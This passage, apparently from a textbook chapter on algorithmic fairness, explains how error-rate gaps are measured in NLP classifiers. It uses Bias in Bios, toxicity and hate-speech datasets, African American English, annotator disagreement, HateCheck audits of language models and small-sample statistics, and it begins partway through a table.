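|---|---|---|
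| Bag-of-words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The classifiers were thus better at recognising women in occupations with many women, and men in occupations with many men. This is unsurprising when the text includes pronouns, because if most nurses in the training data are women, "she" is evidence that someone is a nurse. Using this evidence helps the classifier with typical cases but hurts it with male nurses and female surgeons.

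### How a gap shrinks a minority

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that if a gender makes up less than half of an occupation and has the lower true positive rate, it makes up a smaller share of the people correctly identified than of the occupation. In their test data, 14.6 per cent of surgeons were women. The bag-of-words classifier recognised 54.5 per cent of the female surgeons and 71 per cent of the male ones.

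| Per 1,000 surgeons | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All surgeons | 146 | 854 | 14.6% |
| Recognised as surgeons | 80 | 606 | 11.6% |

The proof takes one line. The ratio of women to men among those recognised is the original ratio multiplied by the ratio of their TPRs:

(146 ÷ 854) × (0.545 ÷ 0.71) = 0.171 × 0.77 = 0.131.

Whenever the second factor is below 1, the women's share falls, even if women are the majority. The condition that they are a minority matters only because the classifier then worsens an existing imbalance. De-Arteaga and colleagues connect this with compounding injustice, an idea Hellman applies to courts.

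The effect can accumulate if the people one classifier recognises become the pool for the next. If the TPRs stayed the same, women would make up 4.4 per cent of the surgeons left after five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds and let the gap depend on the current share of women, as it does across occupations, so the classifier got worse at recognising a minority as it shrank. This is an extreme picture of recruitment, since few people's careers depend on a chain of similar classifiers. The theorem also ignores false positives. A recruiter sees everyone the classifier labels a surgeon, including people who are not surgeons, so the share of women on that list also depends on the false positive rates.

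Deleting names and pronouns, a form of fairness through unawareness, narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same, but large gaps remained in some occupations. To measure how much information about gender was left, the researchers trained another classifier to guess a person's gender from the stripped biography, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. It was right 68 per cent of the time with the recurrent network and 66 per cent with the bag-of-words, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" still indicated a person's gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a curtain but must also ask them to take off their shoes, because the sound of their footsteps reveals their gender.

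The remaining gap may not come entirely from such clues. Male and female surgeons may also specialise in different fields, and a classifier that has seen few biographies from one field will recognise surgeons in that field less often.

Later researchers have reused the biographies many times, including to test large language models. They often summarise the 28 gaps by their root mean square, the square root of the average squared gap. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) still found a root mean square gap of about 11 percentage points after removing indications of gender.

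### Twenty-two metrics in three forms

By 2021 language technology had many other bias metrics, and it was hard to tell which of them measured the same thing. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers in natural language processing (NLP) and found 26 metrics that compare a system's performance across groups. They showed that 22 of these are versions of three general forms. Each form starts with a score for every group, such as its TPR, and differs in what it compares that score with.

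| Form | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Each group with each other group | The TPR gap in Bias in Bios |
| Background | Each group with the whole test set, or with everyone outside the group | The equality differences and average equality gaps from toxicity research |
| Multi-group | All groups at once | The range of a model's scores when only the name in a sentence changes |

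The choice of score matters more than the form, because it determines which idea of fairness the metric measures. One of the 22, Average Group Fairness, compares the probabilities a model gives to the positive class for texts about one group with those for all texts. It includes texts regardless of their true label, so it measures demographic parity. If we keep only the texts whose true label is positive, the same formula measures equal opportunity. Repeating this for each true class tests equalised odds.

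Suppose a program sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Of 100 reviews of films by women, 80 are favourable, compared with 40 of 100 reviews of films by men. In both groups, the program correctly labels 90 per cent of the favourable reviews and mislabels 10 per cent of the unfavourable ones.

| Reviews included | Called favourable, films by women | Called favourable, films by men | Gap |
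|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 42% | 32 points |
| Favourable only | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Unfavourable only | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Czarnowska and colleagues found that separating the classes also helps to locate a problem. They tested sentiment classifiers on template sentences about many groups. For sentences about cisgender people, one model's false negative rate was clearly out of line with the rest, but its false positive rate was not. The model was misjudging only the positive sentences about them. (The paper's own summary of equalised odds, equal "true positive and false negative rates", is a slip, since equalising those two rates gives only equal opportunity.)

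### Sums, averages and the worst-treated group

The way a metric combines groups can change the result as much as the model does. The equality differences of Dixon and colleagues are sums, so they grow with the number of terms. The earlier example, with one term at an FPR of 34 per cent and three at 2 per cent, gave 0.48. Eight terms in the same pattern, with two at 34 per cent and six at 2 per cent, would give 0.96, although the classifier treats the terms just as equally and the average gap is still 0.12.

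Another metric, the Disparity Score, adds up the gaps between all pairs of groups but wrongly divides the total by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. Czarnowska and colleagues' data have three age groups, which form three pairs, and 13 disability groups, which form 78. If the average gap between two groups were the same for both attributes, the Disparity Score would be six times as high for disability as for age.

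Correct averages can also hide one badly treated group. Suppose a model misses 5 per cent of positive cases in each of 19 groups and 45 per cent in a twentieth group of the same size. The overall FNR is 7 per cent, and the groups differ from it by 3.8 points on average, which looks harmless. With only four groups, three at 5 per cent and one at 45 per cent, the average difference would be 15 points. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish the result for each group.

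They also applied the metrics to named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. The model classifies each word, so a missed country name counts as a false negative for the class "place". Other tasks need different scores. Studies of parsers, which work out the grammar of a sentence, compare how many words the parser connects correctly. Studies of machine translation and of programs that extract facts from text often compare *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and the TPR.

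Equal F1 does not guarantee equal error rates. A system with a precision of 0.9 and a TPR of 0.6 for one group, and a precision of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.9 for another, has an F1 of 0.72 for both. It misses 40 per cent of the positive cases in the first group and 10 per cent in the second.

### Changing one word

Error rates compare different texts about different people. One can also take a single text, change the words that indicate a group, and see whether the prediction changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98 per cent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 per cent. They say that a classifier *f* satisfies *counterfactual token fairness* if

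|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε

for every text *x* and every version *x*′ with one identity term swapped for another, where ε is the largest difference they will tolerate.

A classifier can satisfy equalised odds and fail this test. For example, every harmless comment containing "gay" in a test set might be about marriage law, while harmless comments containing "straight" cover many topics. A classifier that flags "gay" except near the word "marriage", and otherwise flags only insults, could label the whole set correctly, with error rates of zero for both terms. But if someone changed "My brother is straight" to "My brother is gay", the classifier would flag it.

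A program can also have a TPR gap even if swapping "he" and "she" never changes its predictions. Suppose it recognises surgeons by the word "trauma" and ignores names and pronouns. If 70 per cent of male surgeons and 50 per cent of female surgeons use that word in their biographies, the TPR gap is 20 points.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, produced this situation with the biographies by training a bag-of-words classifier and then setting the weights of all its gender words to zero. The TPR gap between original and swapped biographies necessarily became zero for every occupation, but the ordinary TPR gap between men and women remained for most. In a neural model with its gender words intact, each measure showed the model favouring a different gender for a few occupations, such as pastor and DJ.

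The two tests agree more closely on template sentences, where every term appears in the same contexts. On these sentences, a classifier whose predictions never change with the term has the same error rates for all terms. But a classifier with equal error rates can still fail the swap test, because it could make the same number of mistakes for each term, in different contexts.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also swapped the gender words in their biographies, after removing first names. Swapping them changed 5.5 per cent of predictions with the bag-of-words model, 12.2 per cent with word embeddings and 4.6 per cent with the recurrent network. They point out that the test shows what the classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's pronouns, not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender. The second question is much harder to answer, because a woman who had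 lived as a man might have had another career and written about it differently.

Some sentences that differ by only one word should not get the same prediction. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that treated them alike would either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark. Garg and colleagues expect fewer such pairs when the original comment is harmless, so they concentrate on harmless comments. Swapping single words also misses differences that involve several words, as when Christians go to church and Jews go to temple.

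Correcting a model for one test may do little for the other. A common remedy is to add a copy of each training text with its gender words swapped. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced the model's response to swaps but did not effectively reduce the TPR gap between men and women. Combining it with resampling or reweighting worked best on both measures together. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* did narrow the TPR gap by adding counterfactual biographies, and this narrowed it more than removing the gender words did. The paper used its own method to generate these texts, so the benefit seems to depend on how the counterfactuals are generated.

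### Does bias in word vectors predict bias in tasks?

Testing a finished system takes labelled data for each group, so many researchers have looked for bias in its word embeddings instead. The most common measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For example, it can calculate how much closer the vectors for a list of mostly male jobs are to words like "he" than to words like "she", do the same for a list of mostly female jobs, and subtract the second result from the first. A WEAT of zero means the two lists have the same association with gender.

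This is useful for fairness in practice only if embeddings with less bias lead to systems with smaller error gaps. When Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, they knew of no research that had confirmed this. They made embeddings more and less biased, trained hundreds of models on them, and compared the embeddings' WEAT scores with the models' gaps in precision and recall (recall is another name for the TPR). Some models detected hate speech, in English or Spanish. Others did coreference resolution, which means working out whom a word like "she" refers to. A biased system may link "she" to a nurse when it refers to a farmer.

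Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation between WEAT and the gaps that held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. For coreference, WEAT moderately predicted the gaps with word2vec embeddings but not with fastText ones. For hate speech there was usually no relation, and sometimes a negative one. Before any adjustment, the precision of English hate-speech detectors built on fastText was ten points higher for hate speech against men than against women, while for those built on word2vec it was four points lower. They conclude that researchers should measure bias in the application itself.

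In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the comparison was often between different biases. A WEAT list that tests whether men are associated with mathematics and women with the arts has little to do with whether a system is more likely to treat doctors as men. They repeated the experiment with 45 versions of each type of embedding and took the words for WEAT from the data for each task. With these words, the correlations for coreference rose from around zero to between 0.83 and 0.91, but those for hate speech stayed between about −0.2 and 0.3.

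This makes WEAT useful for coreference but not for detecting hateful tweets. A plausible reason is that a coreference system has to link a job to a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures, while whether a tweet is hateful depends on much more than its words. Even for coreference, Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT as a substitute. When WEAT was zero, the system's F1 was still about 0.1 higher on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that contradicted them.

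### Comparing methods on fairness and accuracy

Even researchers who measure error gaps directly can reach different conclusions from the same predictions. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, separate two decisions that papers often leave unexplained, which are how to combine the groups within a class and how to combine the classes. They describe many of the options as cases of the *generalised mean*:

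M(*p*) = ((*v*₁^*p* + … + *v*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here the *v*s are the gaps, and a higher *p* gives more weight to large gaps. If three occupations have a TPR gap of 2 points and a fourth has a gap of 30, the ordinary mean (*p* = 1) is 9 points, the root mean square (*p* = 2) is 15, and the maximum (*p* = ∞) is 30. Han and colleagues ask researchers to report which of these they used and why, along with the size of every combination of group and class.

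Comparing methods for reducing bias raises a further problem, because most of them have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness. A paper has to choose one setting for each method before it can say which method is best. Han and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on the biographies, with four groups defined by gender and economic status. They scored each model by its distance from a perfect one:

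distance = √((1 − accuracy)² + (1 − fairness)²)

Fairness here is 1 when there are no TPR gaps. A model with no correction had an accuracy of about 0.82 and a fairness of 0.58, which is a distance of 0.46 from the point where both are 1. The table gives this distance, multiplied by 100, for four correction methods under four of the seven selection rules tested. INLP repeatedly removes information about the group from the model's representation of a text. The other three methods train the model against an opponent that is trained to predict the group.

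| Setting chosen for each method | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness for at most 10 points of accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Shortest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |

Each method comes first under one rule, so an author could make any of them look best by choosing that rule. Han and colleagues propose comparing methods by the area under the whole curve of accuracy and fairness that each can reach. By this measure DADV came first with 44.5, just ahead of A-ADV with 44.0, and INLP came last with 39.8.

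The area under the curve removes one arbitrary choice, but it counts settings that nobody would use, such as very fair models that are rarely right. Han and colleagues allow for this by measuring only the part of the curve above a minimum accuracy or fairness, but someone has to choose that minimum. Their fairness score also counts only TPR gaps, so a method could score well even if it mislabelled female surgeons as nurses and male surgeons as physicians.

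## Can text labels and test sets support a comparison of error rates?

An error rate measures how often a classifier's output differs from the label. A lender's label records whether a borrower repaid or defaulted, but a toxicity label records the opinion of a few annotators, who usually know nothing about the author. If the annotators judge one group's language more harshly than another's, a test of equalised odds still treats their labels as correct.

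### A biased classifier with no measured gap

Suppose a website receives 1,000 posts in each of two dialects, A and B, and 100 in each dialect really are toxic. The annotators recognise every toxic post, but they also mark as toxic 20 per cent of the harmless posts in dialect A and 5 per cent of those in dialect B. The table compares a classifier that copies the annotators' labels exactly with one that flags every toxic post and no others.

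| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that annotators label toxic | 280 | 145 |
| Copying classifier, measured TPR | 100% | 100% |
| Copying classifier, measured FPR | 0% | 0% |
| Copying classifier, harmless posts removed | 180 of 900 (20%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Faultless classifier, measured TPR | 100 of 280 (36%) | 100 of 145 (69%) |
| Faultless classifier, measured FPR | 0% | 0% |
| Faultless classifier, harmless posts removed | 0 | 0 |

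The copying classifier makes no errors against the annotators' labels, so it satisfies equalised odds, although it removes four times as many harmless posts in dialect A. The faultless classifier fails the same test, with a TPR gap of 33 points. If a developer closed this gap by flagging more posts in dialect A, all the extra flagged posts would be harmless.

Most classifiers copy annotators imperfectly. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) assumes that the annotators' labels contain everything a classifier has learned about which posts are really toxic. If *e* is the share of a group's harmless posts that annotators mark as toxic, then

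- real FPR = *e* × measured TPR + (1 − *e*) × measured FPR

A classifier with a measured TPR of 80 per cent and a measured FPR of 10 per cent in both dialects would have an actual FPR of 24 per cent in dialect A and 13.5 per cent in dialect B. This gap of 10.5 points is the annotators' gap of 15 points multiplied by TPR − FPR, which also appears in McNamara's equation. The paper proves that if annotators make mistakes at the same rates in every group, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds on their labels also has equal true positive rates on the correct labels. Annotation errors therefore distort the comparison mainly when they are more common for some groups than for others.

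*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) points out that biased labels make a fairness audit unreliable when they are in the test data, and that a model learns the bias when they are in its training data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that even a small share of flipped labels can worsen the gap in true positive rates between groups. With fairly weak label bias, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data could be better for that group than training on its biased labels.

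An evaluator who cannot correct the labels can still test how a particular kind of error in them would change the result. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for COMPAS, where the labels miss people who reoffend without being caught. Suppose the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data reoffended at the same rate, and the police missed about 296 white reoffenders. If COMPAS had rated 23 per cent of those 296 as higher risk, the same share as for other white defendants with no new arrest, the white false negative rate would be 54 per cent instead of 48, and the gap with Black defendants would grow from 20 to 26 points. The gap would shrink only if COMPAS were better at flagging the reoffenders the police missed than those they arrested, which is unlikely according to the paper.

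### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a dialect with its own grammar, common among Black Americans though not exclusive to them. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" is a neutral way to say "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective rated the AAE sentence 95 per cent toxic and the other 6 per cent.

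"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train hate-speech classifiers. In one, which has about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the other, which has about 100,000, it correlated at 0.35 with the label "abusive". Some of this correlation may come from how researchers found the tweets, since the smaller collection began with a search for terms from a database of hate speech.

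Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly called 46.3 per cent of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in "white-aligned" English, the dialect that the researchers associate with white Americans. These errors include hate speech that it called merely offensive. Among tweets not labelled abusive, the second classifier wrongly called 26.0 per cent of those in AAE abusive, compared with 4.5 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Yet the first classifier's overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94 per cent) than on white-aligned tweets (88 per cent).

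These false positive rates cover only tweets that the annotators had not marked as offensive or abusive. If annotators wrongly marked many AAE tweets, the classifier's flags on those tweets count as correct predictions, and the rates leave out those errors. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found that classifiers trained on each of five Twitter collections tended to flag AAE tweets as abusive at higher rates.

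To test whether more information would change annotators' judgements, Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its estimated dialect, and others saw the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

| Is the tweet offensive? | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Likely race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| To anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
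| To you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the reductions are statistically significant except the one from 26.9 to 23.2 per cent. The experiment shows that toxicity labels depend on what annotators know, but not which labels are right. Workers also read in the instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so some may simply have followed the hint. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Garg and colleagues warn that information about the author can also have the opposite effect by triggering annotators' prejudices.

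In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) asked which features of AAE affect the classifiers' output. They trained two classifiers on the same collections and applied them to 50,000 tweets very probably in AAE. They replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning.

| Share of AAE tweets classified as | All tweets | With swear words | Swear words replaced |
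|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first classifier) | 28% | 96% | 64% |
| Abusive (second classifier) | 20% | 68% | 51% |
| Hateful (second classifier) | 5% | 28% | 5% |

Swearing accounts for much of the effect, though the edited tweets were still more than twice as likely as AAE tweets in general to count as offensive or abusive. When the researchers checked 50 edited tweets, only 78 per cent had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the result but found that its size depended on how they replaced the words.

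Grammar seemed to matter little. Tweets with features such as "finna" (about to), "he be working" (he usually works) or "ain't" got roughly the same classifications as the rest. But all the tweets were in AAE, so the result doesn't show whether a classifier would classify an AAE sentence the same way as its standard English equivalent. Harris and colleagues recommend that comparison for future work.

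These percentages are not error rates, because nobody had labelled the 50,000 tweets. In the first collection, "offensive" also includes any text with swear words, however friendly. By that definition, a classifier that flags 96 per cent of tweets with swear words is nearly always right about them. Using this label to decide which posts to remove would be a mistake, and measuring error rates against it would not reveal the problem.

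Replacing human annotators with language models does not solve this. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, and 18 of them rated texts in AAE as more toxic. The average difference in toxicity ratings was much smaller than the difference in professionalism ratings.

### Whose judgement is the label?

Annotators often disagree about how to label a text, whatever its dialect. In HateXplain, three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that they disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority's labels had an overall accuracy of 69 per cent, but it matched the majority on 80 per cent of the test posts where all three annotators had agreed and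 on only 58 per cent of the others.

The 58 per cent is less bad than it looks, because when two annotators outvote a third, each annotator has only a two-in-three chance of being in the majority. But it does affect comparisons between groups, because if posts about one group divide annotators more often, a classifier will tend to make more measured errors on them, even if it handles clear cases equally well for every group.

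Carelessness does not seem to explain most of this disagreement. HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58 per cent of cases where two annotators disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, at least half of the words highlighted by either were highlighted by both. They had apparently noticed the same words but disagreed about whether those words made the post hateful. Muhumuza and colleagues also trained one classifier on the share of votes for each label and another with a separate output for each annotator. Neither did better on the disputed posts.

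For comparisons between groups, it matters whether the raters who disagree are members of the group or outsiders. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts. *ModelCitizens* uses the term *amplified harm* for cases where outsiders object to something that members consider harmless, and *missed harm* for cases where outsiders overlook something that members find toxic. If we take the members' label as the truth, these are the outsiders' false positives and false negatives. Amplified harm was more common for posts about women, Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people, and missed harm for posts about Asian people.

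Suvarna and colleagues recommend members' ratings as the standard. In their tests, the same language model agreed with members on 75.2 per cent of 669 test posts when trained on members' ratings, 72.3 per cent when trained on outsiders' ratings, and 74.9 per cent when trained on both combined. The difference between training on members' ratings alone and training on both is only two posts.

Members of a group also disagree with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three slurs that Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have partly *reclaimed*, meaning they use them among themselves without hostility. For each slur, between six and nine people from the group judged 100 texts. Their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators came from professional networks in AI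 and are unlikely to be typical, but their low agreement suggests that group membership doesn't guarantee correct labels.

A developer therefore has to choose whose labels to use, even if only by accepting whoever signs up for the task. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs than to those of other annotators. *Jury Learning* (2022) proposes that developers state explicitly whose views should settle disagreements. An evaluator can also calculate the gap separately with members' and outsiders' labels. If the gap has the same direction with both, it probably does not depend on whose labels are used.

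### The same sentence about seven groups

Error rates can also differ because the test sentences about each group differ. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) separated this effect from the effect of the group's name. They used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test cases about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. It includes 421 templates that are identical for all seven groups, 325 hateful and 96 not. In September 2026 they asked four language models to classify each sentence as hateful or not and give a brief reason.

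All four did well overall. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true negative rate, was between 95 and 97 per cent. To compare groups, Wang and Song calculated an *excess error*:

- excess error for a group = average over templates of (error for that group − mean error for the other six)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women and the version about only one other group, the template adds 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, to the total for women before averaging.

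Part of GLM-5.3-Flash's apparent bias in false positives seems to have come from the test set. The model wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of the non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6 per cent for any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the 96 non-hateful templates with fixed wording, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Wang and Song conclude that gaps in false positives largely disappear under this control, but this gap seems to have shrunk by about half.

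The false negatives were different, because the models missed hateful sentences about women more often even when the wording was fixed:

| Model | Excess false negative rate for women (points) | 95% interval | After adding a definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 | not given |

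The models' stated reasons suggest an explanation. Hy4 labelled contempt for "these trans people" as hate speech against a protected group, but labelled the same contempt for "these women" as a strong personal dislike. In 30 templates, it missed the hate speech in the sentence about women but recognised it in the version about another group. In 22 of these, it described the hostility towards women as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status for another group. A model's explanation may not reveal how it reached its answer, so Wang and Song treat these reasons only as its stated criteria.

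They then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. The reductions for Hy4 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant. The interval for the change in DeepSeek's gap runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so the definition could have removed nearly all of the gap or none of it. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4 became worse at recognising hatred of immigrants, with its excess rising from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The reason given in several of these answers was that immigrants were not on the list.

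One objection is that changing only the group named in a sentence can also change the rest of its meaning. "That woman" is an ordinary way to point someone out, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. A threat against "that woman" may therefore be less clearly an attack on a group, although HateCheck labels both versions hateful. This could explain some of the gap, but not Hy4's failure to identify "Women are just so sickening" as hateful, since that sentence is clearly about women in general.

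The study also shows that some errors depend on how the label is defined. All four models were wrong on the same 26 cases, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. Of the 26 texts, 24 were abusive but did not attack a protected group, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such texts non-hateful, but the models classified them as hateful. Someone with a broader definition of hate speech would count these answers as correct.

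### What fixed wording leaves out

Ghosh and colleagues chose templates for their study of seven countries because ordinary sentences would have introduced many unknown correlations. But fixed wording excludes language that only some groups use. The controlled comparison therefore omits GLM's eight errors on reclaimed slurs, though similar errors on a real site would remove harmless posts, mostly by members of the groups that have reclaimed those words.

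The best remedy is to use both kinds of test. Error rates on a representative sample of real posts show what each group experiences, and templates help to explain the differences. Asking local people about the words in the templates also helps. When Ghosh and colleagues did this in Nigeria, raters found some words that the team had expected to be harmless slightly more offensive than words it had taken for insults.

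### What fifty examples can show

Real samples often contain few posts about small groups, and each error rate uses only some of them. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5 of 50 harmless posts about a group, an FPR of 10 per cent. The usual formula for the standard error gives

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50) = 0.042.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from 1.7 to 18.3 per cent. This approximation is poor when there are few errors. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives about 4 to 21 per cent.

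If the same classifier wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 harmless posts about everyone else, or 5 per cent, the group's rate is twice as high. But the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +13 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no gap. A classifier with a true FPR of 5 per cent has an 8 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 50 posts, so finding no errors would not show whether the rates differ either.

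Comparing the highest and lowest rates among many groups makes the problem worse. If ten groups each have 50 harmless posts and a true FPR of 10 per cent, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average through chance alone. An evaluator who reports only this difference will usually find a large violation of equalised odds where none exists.

The simplest remedy is to collect more examples from small groups, but precision improves slowly. Measuring an FPR of 10 per cent to within 2 percentage points takes about 860 harmless posts. Testing the same sentences for every group also helps, because differences in difficulty between sentences then cancel out. Wang and Song calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of templates from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the excess each time. They kept all versions of a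 template together because a model that gets one version wrong is more likely to get the others wrong too.

The number of comparisons in a study also matters. Four models, seven groups and two kinds of error give 56 intervals, and we would expect two or three to exclude zero by chance even if every model treated all groups alike. GLM's excess for Black people, with an interval starting at 0.2, could easily be one of these. Hy4's excess for women is much harder to attribute to chance. But even a narrow interval accounts only for chance in the choice of examples. If the labels are biased, a larger sample will narrow the interval without removing the bias.

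### Guessing who belongs to which group

Researchers who do not know a writer's gender or race sometimes infer gender from first names, or race from surnames and addresses. Sap and colleagues inferred dialect with a model that had learned from 60 million tweets which words are typical of places with different racial populations, and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) did the same. Both used dialect as a stand-in for race, although many Black people do not write in African American English and some people who do are not Black.

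Mistakes in such guesses usually mix the groups and make a gap in error rates look smaller. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20 per cent of 1,000 harmless posts by members of a minority and 5 per cent of 9,000 harmless posts by everyone else. The evaluator's method correctly assigns 700 of the minority's posts to the minority, but also assigns 300 of the other posts to it.

| Group assigned by the evaluator | Posts by the minority | Posts by others | Wrongly flagged | Measured FPR |
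|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 700 | 300 | 140 + 15 | 15.5% |
| Others | 300 | 8,700 | 60 + 435 | 5.5% |

The method assigns 94 per cent of posts to the right group, yet the measured gap is 10 points instead of 15. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes the same effect in regressions that use inferred race. Estimated disparities shrink towards the majority group even when the inference is accurate overall.

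If an evaluator knows how often the method is right, it is possible to correct for this. Let *a* be the share of posts assigned to the minority that really belong to it, and *b* the corresponding share for the other group. Then

- measured gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × real gap

Here *a* is 0.70 and *b* is about 0.97, so dividing 10 by 0.67 gives the real gap of 15 points. The evaluator could estimate *a* and *b* by asking a small sample of authors.

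This correction assumes that mistakes about the group are unrelated to whether the classifier flags a post. That is doubtful with dialect, because both may depend on the same words. Suppose half of the minority's harmless posts are in its dialect, with an FPR of 35 per cent, and the rest are in standard English, with an FPR of 5 per cent. The minority's overall FPR is still 20 per cent, but a method that identifies the minority only by its dialect will compare 35 per cent with 5 per cent and report a gap of 30 points instead of 15.

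Sap and colleagues checked their results on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. One of their classifiers gave tweets by Black users an average probability of 20 per cent of being offensive, compared with 13.5 per cent for tweets by white users. The difference was larger on another set of tweets sorted by inferred dialect, where the figures were 39 and 19 per cent. Neither set had toxicity labels, so this check compares rates of positive predictions, as demographic parity does. Without labels, Sap and colleagues also had to assume that tweets in each dialect are equally toxic on average.

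Self-reported membership is the best remedy when people are willing to give it. Otherwise, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* suggests that a trusted third party could hold the sensitive data, or that auditors could link records while protecting privacy. It also mentions partial identification, reporting the whole range of gaps that the imperfect data allow instead of a single figure. An evaluator can also treat dialect itself as the protected attribute, provided the conclusion is about how a classifier treats AAE and not about how it treats Black people.

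## What do error-rate audits of current language models show?

A large language model can classify cases without training for the task. A user describes a person or pastes in a comment, lists the possible answers and treats the model's choice as the prediction. If the data also record each case's label and group, equalised odds applies to the model as it does to a credit score.

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Boxin Wang and colleagues, included an early error-rate audit. They turned US census records into text, asked the models whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, and calculated the equalised odds difference between groups such as men and women. GPT-4 was more accurate, but it had larger gaps when base rates in the test data differed between groups. Predictions became less fair when the examples in the prompt had a much higher share of high earners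 among men than among women, and a few balanced examples made them fairer.

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the same census data with newer models. The table gives their results by sex for prompts without examples. The TPR gap is the difference between men and women in the share of high earners the model identifies. The last column is the average of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps.

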